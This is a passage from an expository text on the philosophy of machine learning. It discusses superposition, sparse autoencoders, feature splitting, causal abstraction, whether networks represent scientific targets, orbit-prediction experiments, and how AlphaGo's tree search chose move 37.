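When two features are present, each reading is half what it should be. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the network can't distinguish the text from one that mentions none of them.

Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others. The squared errors add up to 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so the average is

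3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The network could instead give cows and cars a unit each and ignore clouds, which would give an average error of p. Superposition has a lower average error than this when features are rare. If each feature is present in 10% of texts, the error is 0.0165 with superposition and 0.1 when ignoring clouds. If each is present in half of them, the errors are 0.56 and 0.5, so ignoring clouds is slightly better.

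Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained. These follow a formula that *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives as

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where the columns of W are the feature directions, x lists which features are present and how strongly, b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In one case, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

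Interference is much less of a problem in a large layer, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Superposition would also explain polysemantic units. In the triangle, the first unit's value is 1 for cows and −0.5 for either cars or clouds, so the unit does not correspond to any one feature. But Barez, Wu and colleagues caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic units can also arise in networks with enough units for every feature to have its own.

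### Recovering the features

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, researchers can try to recover the list. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. Its encoder turns a set of activations x into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂, … , fₘ, none of them negative and most of them zero. Its decoder has a direction d for each number and rebuilds the activations as

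x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

leaving out a constant. The directions together form a dictionary with m entries. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises active entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the entries smaller.

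The triangle shows why the penalty helps. A dictionary that contains the three feature directions can rebuild "cars" with one entry at strength 1, so the penalty is λ. A dictionary of left, right, up and down can also rebuild every point exactly, but for "cars" it uses left at 0.5 and up at 0.87, so the penalty is 1.37λ. Training therefore favours the directions that the network used.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths. If the true strength is 1 and the autoencoder gives the right direction a strength of s, the loss is (1 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9. Some later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and allowing only a fixed number of entries to be active at once.

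*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a language model with a single layer. According to Anthropic's short summary of the same name, this split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. Researchers have since extracted millions of features from larger models. Many of these respond to one recognisable thing, far more clearly than single units do, and in some cases changing a feature's activity changes the model's output in the expected way.

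By 2026 the method's problems were also well known, and Barez and colleagues list several. In a badly tuned autoencoder, between 10% and 50% of the entries may almost never be active. An entry can also have gaps. An entry for words that start with S may stay inactive for "short" because a more specific entry for "short" is active instead. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their entries.

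A stricter test is to put the reconstructions back into the model. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues did this with a related method in an 18-layer language model, and the modified model's most likely next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. For any single prompt, they could make the match exact by adding a correction for the reconstruction error at each layer and copying some intermediate results from the original run. They could then trace how the features led to that one answer. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say that a central obstacle to explanations covering more than one prompt is connections that result only from features sharing dimensions, like the −0.5 between cows and cars.

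### Feature splitting

Whoever trains a sparse autoencoder chooses the size of its dictionary, and that choice affects which features it finds. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text, an effect called feature splitting. If a network had one true list of features, we might expect large enough dictionaries to converge on it.

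Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this expectation in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They counted a list of features as canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of features that cannot be divided further. To test for completeness, they added entries from a 1,536-entry dictionary for the language model GPT-2 to a 768-entry dictionary. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For example, it had no equivalent of the larger dictionary's entry for the phrase "make sure".

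A second autoencoder was trained on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries to test whether the entries divide further. It broke down an entry for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Such breakdowns are far from complete, since the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, but they are still evidence against the idea that the entries of a large dictionary are the basic parts.

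The sparsity penalty helps to explain why large dictionaries contain such combinations. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and a larger one nine, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions, the small dictionary reconstructs a blue square with two entries at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single entry halfway between the two directions reaches the same point at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours a "blue square" entry even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

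Some researchers conclude that the training objective needs fixing. *C²R* (2026) attributes feature splitting to penalties that treat each input separately, and adds a term that rewards using entries consistently across inputs. Its ideal is one entry for each meaningful feature.

The shortest description of a network may not use human categories. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied a language model completing sentences about two people. Autoencoders split a yes/no property, the order of the two names, into ten or more dictionary entries with no obvious meaning. Training autoencoders from new random starting points and on new data produced similar entries more often than chance would, so the splitting was not just noise.

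Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity in one explanation and break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that scientific understanding often needs several models suited to different purposes. On this view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand, predict and change what a network does. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and using the one that suits the task.

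Pluralism deals well with the base64 example. The single entry and the three entries describe the same thing at different levels of detail, so both descriptions can be right. It deals less well with the entry for words starting with S, because anyone who used that entry to detect such words would miss "short", whatever level of detail they wanted. Pluralism also gives no obvious reason why two autoencoders of the same size, trained for the same purpose, should differ in about half of their entries.

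### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* what happens if we fix an explanation's purpose and level of detail in advance. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards.

We can see how this might fail by giving the exclusive-or network a second copy of a and of b, which also contribute to the output. The output is now 0 or 2, so the answers are the same. Suppose we look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when we remove the rest. There are 15 ways to keep at least one of the four units, and seven of them give the right answer on every input.

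Méloux and colleagues studied trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two middle layers of three units each and computed exclusive or. They found 85 circuits in it that worked perfectly. When they interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. When they increased the middle layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

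These networks and tasks are tiny, so large networks may behave differently. But the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks they do, because Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Part of the problem is that running a circuit alone is a weak test. All seven circuits in our doubled network can produce the right output on their own, but that does not make each of them the mechanism. Suppose one input is 1 and we set the first copy of a to zero. If only the first copies produced the answer, it would change to 0. It stays at 1 because the second copy of a is still active, so the correct account includes both copies. But this reply doesn't apply to the two algorithms, because both passed interchange interventions in the full network.

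A pragmatist could accept several explanations of a network if each one gives good predictions and control. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which seem to describe different underlying things but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable as long as their predictions match in the cases we care about. If they predict different behavior after we change the network, we can run the experiment and reject at least one.

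### When is an explanation faithful?

Causal abstraction is a more demanding standard, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied to neural networks. It relates a network to a simpler algorithm through a translation τ, which assigns values of the algorithm's variables to states of the network. The algorithm is a faithful abstraction if it makes no difference whether we intervene first and then translate, or translate first and then intervene:

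τ(network after a change) = algorithm after the corresponding change.

In the original exclusive-or network, τ translates b = 1 as "both inputs are 1" and b = 0 as "not both". The answer is 0 whether we set b to 1 in the network and translate the output, or set "both inputs are 1" to true in the algorithm and run it.

Researchers often score an algorithm by the share of interchange interventions whose results it predicts. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction also requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify anything it leaves out. An explanation of the doubled network that mentioned only the first copies would not meet this standard. Williams and colleagues think causal abstraction leaves room for pluralism, since a detailed algorithm and a rough one can both be faithful to the same network.

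Faithfulness cannot be the only standard. A network is a perfectly faithful abstraction of itself, so a complete list of its weights would meet that standard. We also need a reason to prefer simpler explanations.

Gauderis and colleagues try to define what counts as an explanation with what they call compositional interpretability. They want an explanation to describe each part of the network separately, with descriptions that combine into an account of the whole. Each description must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen margin of error. Calling a part "a mathematical function", for instance, would be true but too vague to meet this requirement.

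They measure simplicity by description length:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

The first term measures complexity and the second measures unfaithfulness. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on unfaithfulness and look for the shortest explanation within it, rather than simply minimising the total. Suppose one explanation of a classifier takes 200 bits and is wrong about 5% of cases, while another takes 600 bits and is never wrong. A student who wants the general idea could set a loose limit and choose the first, but an engineer checking a medical device might need the second. The limit can therefore depend on the purpose, and once someone has set it, the framework can rank the explanations.

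Researchers can also rewrite a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes, which Gauderis and colleagues call compressive refinement. Their example is a model that identifies both an animal and its colour. The two tasks appear tangled together in the original network, but separate parts handle them in the rewritten one. The rewritten network may reach the same outputs by different steps, as two programs can sort the same list in different ways. Gauderis and colleagues can answer this objection by measuring the error on interventions as well as on ordinary inputs.

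It is harder to say what counts as short, because description length depends on the language, as it did for the guarantees about generalisation. Here the language has to be one that people understand. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals and abilities. To avoid asking people to judge every explanation, they measure the complexity of the network's structure and derive a condition under which a shorter structure guarantees a shorter explanation for people. The order of the two names is a reason to think this condition may not always hold, since the most compact description of a network might divide up a property that people find simple.

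### Do networks converge on the same parts?

We would have more reason to believe in one true decomposition if different networks arrived at it independently. One definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues consider relies on this idea. It counts a property as a feature if any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit to it. "Cat" and "car" might pass this test, but the mixture "cat plus car" would not, even though it also has a direction.

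The boldest claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, that better models converge on the structure of reality. Their evidence was that such models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, as in this example:

| Pair of inputs | Similarity in model A | Similarity in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cow and buffalo | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Cow and truck | 0.1 | 0.2 |
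| Buffalo and truck | 0.2 | 0.1 |

These two invented models largely agree, even if no unit in one resembles a unit in the other. The method can also compare an image model given the photographs with a language model given their captions. Huh and colleagues found growing agreement even between these two kinds of model.

Much of this agreement disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, as described earlier. Barez and colleagues distinguish two claims about convergence. There is good evidence that similar algorithms and patterns of computation recur in different networks. The evidence that representations converge is weaker, and recent studies have found it fragile. If only the algorithms recur, researchers may have to find out again for each new model where and how it implements them.

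Landau and Keren object that even perfect agreement would not show what the models represent. In the example of three features in two dimensions, cows, cars and clouds lie at the corners of a triangle. A network that stored red, green and blue could use exactly the same triangle, so the shape does not determine what the corners represent.

Huh and colleagues' method improves on this by comparing two models on the same inputs, but it still cannot separate an animal's appearance from the grass it stands on. Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. These structures might be similar partly because the datasets overlap.

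Landau and Keren suggest using mechanistic interpretability to study what internal states do in particular tasks. If two models both place cows close to buffalo, researchers could shift each model's state for "cow" towards "truck" and then ask each model about milk, wheels and grazing. If the same answers changed in both models, that would be better evidence of a shared representation than their similar geometry.

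## Can an opaque network help us understand the world?

Even a perfect explanation of how a network works would not by itself explain the things it makes predictions about. AlphaFold2, a DeepMind network, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 contest, its predictions for two thirds of the test cases were as accurate as laboratory measurements. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote that an earlier version had improved prediction but had not directly increased our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

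Scientists often learn about the world from models, such as equations and computer simulations. Philosophers disagree about whether a network can be a model of this kind when nobody can interpret its weights.

### Having representations and being one

Boge points out that a network might have representations, or might itself be a scientific representation. A network has representations if its internal states carry content for the system, which theories such as teleosemantics try to explain. It is a scientific representation if, as a whole, it stands for something scientists want to study. For example, a wooden model of a bridge represents the bridge for the engineers who use it, but nothing inside the model represents anything for the model itself.

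Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, considers it trivial that networks have internal representations, at least in the sense common in neuroscience and AI research. Duede argues that networks also represent their targets in the way scientific models do, because researchers use the input and output numbers to stand for things in the world, such as a basketball player's height and points per game. But Duede thinks we are justified in treating networks only as highly idealised models, which omit or distort most features of their targets.

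The comparison is with two older kinds of model. In a simple statistical equation,

points per game = b₀ + b₁ × height + b₂ × weight,

nearly every part has a meaning. For example, b₁ is the number of extra points that go with each extra centimetre of height, for players of the same weight. A lattice gas, by contrast, simulates a fluid as particles that hop around a grid according to simple rules. It reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but a physicist who studied the grid to learn what real fluids are made of would draw false conclusions. Duede thinks that networks are more like the grid than the equation, since we have no good reason to think that the units between input and output stand for particular aspects of the target.

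Many researchers would say that we can learn about the world by examining a network's layers. In 2018 a team trained a network to predict the energy change when elements form a compound. They reported that its first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers represented interactions between elements. Duede objects that the team had assumed from the start that layers combine simple concepts into complex ones. We know only that each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before. A later layer could preserve a lot of information about the elements and still represent only the previous layer, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard preserves a lot of information about the orchard but is a photograph of the painting.

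This is an argument about the burden of proof, and researchers have gathered more evidence since 2023. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites studies that applied sparse autoencoders to networks trained on protein sequences and found features matching known binding sites and structural motifs. Networks trained on gene activity in single cells did less well. Their internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. So some networks may represent their targets in more detail than Duede expected, but we have to check each one.

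### Can a network be a toy model?

Philosophers use the term "surrogative inference" for reasoning from a model to the system it represents. For example, a physicist can work out how a stiffer spring would affect a real oscillating mass by changing the stiffness in an equation. Boge objects that networks do not support this kind of reasoning. Each term in the physicist's equation stands for a property of the spring or the mass, but researchers do not use a network's weights to stand for anything in the system they study.

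Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, replies that scientists already learn from toy models, which are not very similar to their targets either. According to *It's not a game* (2019), a toy model can distort its target without misrepresenting it, provided that scientists interpret it appropriately. For instance, a model of a ball on a frictionless slope distorts the slope, but nobody who understands the model concludes that real slopes have no friction. Sullivan thinks the same standard should apply to networks.

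In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, a 2026 paper for the Philosophy of Science Association, Kieval agrees that idealisation is not the problem. Physicists can learn from a model of a ball on a frictionless slope because they know which part of the model stands for the ball and which for the slope. But people who use networks usually read off the prediction without working out what the parts of the network stand for.

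Some philosophers take the less demanding view that a model represents its target if scientists can justify the inferences they draw from it. But Kieval notes that a leading version of this view still requires scientists to interpret the model's parts using what they know about the target. Without that requirement, a falling barometer might count as a scientific representation of a storm, and the concept would be of little use.

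Kieval proposes looking at how engineers design a network. If one amino acid in a protein is 5 units from a second, and the second is 4 units from a third, the first and third can be at most 9 units apart. The designers of AlphaFold2 arranged its layers to favour estimates consistent with this rule. Kieval calls this indirect characterisation. The designers cannot say what each artificial neuron stands for, but they have used their knowledge of proteins to limit what the network is likely to learn. This gives them some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think its internal states track real structure. A standard network applied to protein data without such knowledge gives weaker grounds for thinking so.

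This is a reasonable account of why scientists trust some networks more than others. But the rule about distances holds for any three points in space, so it does not explain why a protein folds into one shape rather than another.

### Conditions for understanding

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), asks when a network's prediction lets a scientist understand why something happens. Suppose a meteorologist trains a network on past weather, and it correctly predicts a thunderstorm. She knows how to train the network and what its inputs and outputs mean, but little about what happens in between. To understand why the storm occurred, according to Beisbart, she needs:

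- an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the storm, includes something like a law, cause or mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information;
- an explanation that is correct, at least in its central respects;
- some acceptance of this explanation;
- the ability to reason with it, for example about what would have happened in drier air;
- a justification for accepting it.

Beisbart concludes that scientists in this position typically do not meet these conditions. The meteorologist can argue that the air was in a certain state yesterday, that today's weather depends on yesterday's in the way the network computes, and that this is why there was a storm. But she cannot tell whether the network's computation contains the laws of moving fluids or only a large collection of correlations. In an ordinary weather simulation, programmers put those laws in, so they know the laws are there.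 She may have good reason to believe that her network contains an explanation without having the explanation herself, just as we may trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing where it is ourselves.

Networks can still help scientists find explanations. Beisbart discusses a climate study that used another kind of machine-learning model. The researchers ran it with and without the effect of human greenhouse gas emissions, and it reproduced the observed warming only when they included the emissions. If the model is accurate and no other cause changes along with emissions, the comparison supports the claim that emissions are a cause of the warming. It does not show how emissions warm the planet, which climate scientists already knew from physics.

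In the earlier *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argued that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is a greater obstacle to understanding than opacity. Beisbart replies that even with excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations in the weather, we might still not know whether it contains an explanation of them.

A network's success may be evidence that it represents the world accurately. Many philosophers argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) extend this argument to systems such as AlphaFold2 and conclude that these systems may accurately represent critical aspects of their targets. But *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) gives a familiar counterexample to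 any simple version of this inference. Ptolemy accurately predicted the positions of the planets with a system of circles moving on circles, although his theory of the heavens was false.

### Planets without gravity

Planets also provide a good test for networks, because we know the law that governs them. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that they move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained this by a force,

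F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean they accounted for all the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was.

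Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, this time to output the force on a planet. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger experiment, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. It found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

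F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which makes the force depend only on the planet's mass. Three of the five formulas left out distance altogether. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

That comparison may seem unfair. The force depends on the planet's mass, but the network could not have learned this mass from the planet's positions, because a light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying the force at two points in every test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose masses can be inferred from their movements. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

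They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most answers were poor, even though such models can easily state Newton's law.

### Ellipses or forces?

A network can predict orbits accurately without calculating a force. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where the sun's pull produces an acceleration of 1/r² at distance r. We record the planet's position every 0.2 units of time, and the last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0).

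Newton's method needs only these two positions. Without a force, the planet would repeat its last step and reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 to the left, so it reaches (0.980, 0.199). Kepler's method uses many earlier positions to determine that the orbit is a circle and that the planet covers 0.2 radians per step. The next position is therefore (cos 0.2, sin 0.2), which is also (0.980, 0.199).

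In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that networks can learn something like either method. They first identified a weakness in the original experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of adjustable numbers, which started out random. The network therefore had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other. When Liu and colleagues applied a probe to these lists in the trained network, it recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. This imprecision could make it hard to compute a force that depends on exact distances.

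Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on the coordinates themselves, with random noise added so the networks would learn to cope with small errors. They varied how many past positions a network could use, then used probes to look for the force and the dimensions of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

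The networks with 100 positions also predicted more accurately over long periods, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So if we chose the network with the best predictions, we would choose Kepler's method over Newton's. This counts against the hope that better prediction will by itself lead to deeper explanations. It is less of a problem for Rowbottom and colleagues, who can say that an ellipse is a critical aspect of an orbit. But we cannot tell from a network's accuracy which aspect it has captured.

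The Newtonian result also depends on restricting the network to two positions, so that it more or less has to work out the effect of the force to predict the third. Two positions were enough only because every sun in the new simulations had the same pull, whereas the suns' masses varied by a factor of ten in the original data. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew what to look for, and probing for force is of little use to someone who hasn't already thought of it.

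Beisbart raises a similar problem about a 2023 study in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from the real orbits of the solar system. They had built their network around forces between pairs of bodies and supplied two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out". Liu and colleagues assumed much less, only that the recent past is enough to determine what happens next, but they still chose this assumption because they knew it holds in Newton's mechanics.

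In another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) suggests that the extra training in Vafa and colleagues' test overwrites the physics that researchers are trying to find. It measured how much training of this kind changes a network's weights, and found changes of less than 2% in the early layers but more than 10% in deeper layers. Large changes do not prove that there was any physics to overwrite, but they make a failed test weaker evidence that the network never learned the law. The poor map of positions is separate evidence, because Liu and colleagues found it in the network before any extra training.

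### Reusable mechanisms

Posner and colleagues take the orbit experiment as evidence that scientific discovery requires more than predictive mappings from inputs to outputs. It requires mechanisms, which they define much as Machamer and colleagues do, and write as

m = (V, f),

where V stands for the entities and f for their activities. For gravity, V includes the masses and positions of the bodies, and f describes how the force between them changes their motion. To predict, we run a mechanism forwards. To explain, we have to find out which mechanisms produced what we observed.

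Posner and colleagues argue that a good explanation accounts for as many observations as possible with as few reusable mechanisms as possible. Newton's law applies to planets, falling apples and tides, whereas an ellipse fitted to the orbit of Mars cannot be used to predict how an apple falls. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions whether or not the network can reuse parts of its computation elsewhere. Researchers cannot extract a mechanism that the network has not learned, however good their tools. Posner and colleagues therefore propose designing each network around a library of mechanisms that it can combine and reuse.

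Liu and colleagues' results support the idea that design matters, but they also suggest that training on prediction can be enough if the design is right, since their networks never received a force as a training target. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that uses forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Testing this would be a good way to find out whether the network has learned a reusable mechanism or only a quantity that helps with these particular orbits.

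Such tests are harder when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. Mathematics is easier because people can study a proof without understanding the network that found it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, November 2026) examines a network that estimates how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red, which astronomers use to work out its distance. The network did better when it had images as well as brightness measurements, especially for dusty galaxies and those that cover a larger area of the sky. Most of this improvement came from the first of the twelve blocks of layers in its encoder.

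They could not tell whether the computation in that block matches any known operation in astrophysics. Their tools may be too limited, or the network may be using a real regularity that astronomers have not described. Boge calls the second possibility the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. In that case, astronomers would need a new concept to explain why the network's estimates are accurate.

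## Does AlphaGo understand Go?

It is hard to tell whether a network has understood galaxies when astronomers do not fully understand them either. Board games avoid this problem, because people wrote the rules and can always tell who has won. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture the opponent's stones by enclosing them. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Philosophers disagree about whether AlphaGo understood Go, and one has asked whether it played Go at all.

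### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In principle, a program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and that a game lasts about 150 turns. That makes 250¹⁵⁰, or roughly 10³⁶⁰, possible games, compared with about 10¹²⁴ for chess. That is too many to search, so AlphaGo had to limit its search to a few moves in each position and judge positions without playing every game to the end. It used a separate network for each task.

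The policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move, and it was right 57% of the time on new positions. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself until it beat the original in more than 80% of games.

The value network estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 to +1. When Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete games between people, it memorised the results. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but have the same winner, so the network could recognise the game instead of judging the position. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the stronger policy network play 30 million games against itself and took only one position from each. After training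 on these positions, the value network's error was 0.226 on them and 0.234 on new ones.

During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. Each simulation started from the current position and followed a path of possible moves until it reached a position that was new to the search. The program evaluated that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. A much simpler policy chose the moves in the quick game. It predicted human moves only 24% of the time, but it took two millionths of a second to choose a move, whereas the policy network took three thousandths. The program then added this evaluation to the average for every move along the path.

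At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average evaluation so far. P is its prior, the probability that the policy network gave it before any search. N is the number of simulations that have tried any move from the same position, n is the number that have tried this move, and c is a constant. Everything after Q is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as more simulations try the move. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often rather than the one with the highest average, because a few lucky simulations can inflate the average of a rarely tried move.

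The priors came from the weaker policy network, which had learned only to predict human moves. Silver and colleagues found that this network worked better in the search than the stronger copy trained by reinforcement learning, presumably because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played its most famous move, move 37, in the second game against Lee. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver recalling that Go players learn from an early age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Google estimated that a person would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. According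 to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee had thought the program was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but when he saw this move he decided that the program was creative.

A simplified example shows how the search can choose a move with such a low prior. Suppose only two moves are legal. Move A is conventional and has a prior of 0.9999, and move B has a prior of 0.0001. Every simulation of A gives an evaluation of 0.1, and every simulation of B would give 0.2, so B is better. We set c to 5 and count the average evaluation of an untried move as 0.

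| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.595 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| About 58,300 | 58,300 | 0 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| One more | 58,300 | 1 | 0.121 | 0.260 |
| About 116,600 | 58,300 | 58,300 | 0.129 | 0.200 |

For a long time the search does not try B. A's bonus shrinks with every visit, while B's grows slowly because N rises and n stays at 0. After about 58,300 simulations, B's score edges ahead and the program first tries it. The evaluation of 0.2 replaces the assumed 0, and every simulation then goes to B, which eventually becomes the most visited move. If the search stopped at 100,000 simulations, it would already have found the better move, but A would still have more visits. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) describes how AlphaGo guards against this by continuing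 to search if the most visited move does not also have a high average.

In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low prior. The example suggests that this does not follow, since B is only slightly better than A but is still chosen because the search is long enough.

KataGo, a later and stronger program, rates move 37 as a good move but not the only one, and one of its recent networks gives the move a prior of about 25%. So the move was probably less decisive than its fame suggests. AlphaGo gave it a low prior because people rarely played such moves, which doesn't show that they are hard to recognise as good.

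### The look-up machine

*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) begins with a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so in principle someone could write a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation and store the replies in an enormous table. A machine that looked up its replies there would converse as well as a person without being intelligent. If so, we cannot conclude from a system's behaviour alone that it is intelligent, because it also matters how the system produces that behaviour.

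Lyre thinks this objection applies to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions per second and evaluated them by rules that drew on grandmasters' knowledge. Lyre finds the objection much less plausible for AlphaGo, to the extent that AlphaGo taught itself.

Deep Blue also calculated most of its moves rather than looking them up. Plaat explains that it combined a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores each position. It could therefore find moves in positions that nobody had stored. AlphaGo also searches and evaluates. An important difference is that AlphaGo's evaluations came from training, whereas people designed Deep Blue's.

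A program can also teach itself to play a game and still be a look-up table. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions. A program could store a value for each position, start them all at 0 and correct them by temporal-difference learning over many games against itself. It could learn to play perfectly without any human examples, and it would still choose its moves by looking up values in a table.

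A better test is how a system performs on new cases. The value network trained on complete games was partly a look-up table, since its error nearly doubled on new games. The later version performed almost as well on new positions as on those it was trained on. Go games soon reach positions that have never occurred before, so AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee by retrieving stored answers. Lyre is right that AlphaGo is not Block's machine, but Deep Blue also passes this test, and it did not teach itself anything.

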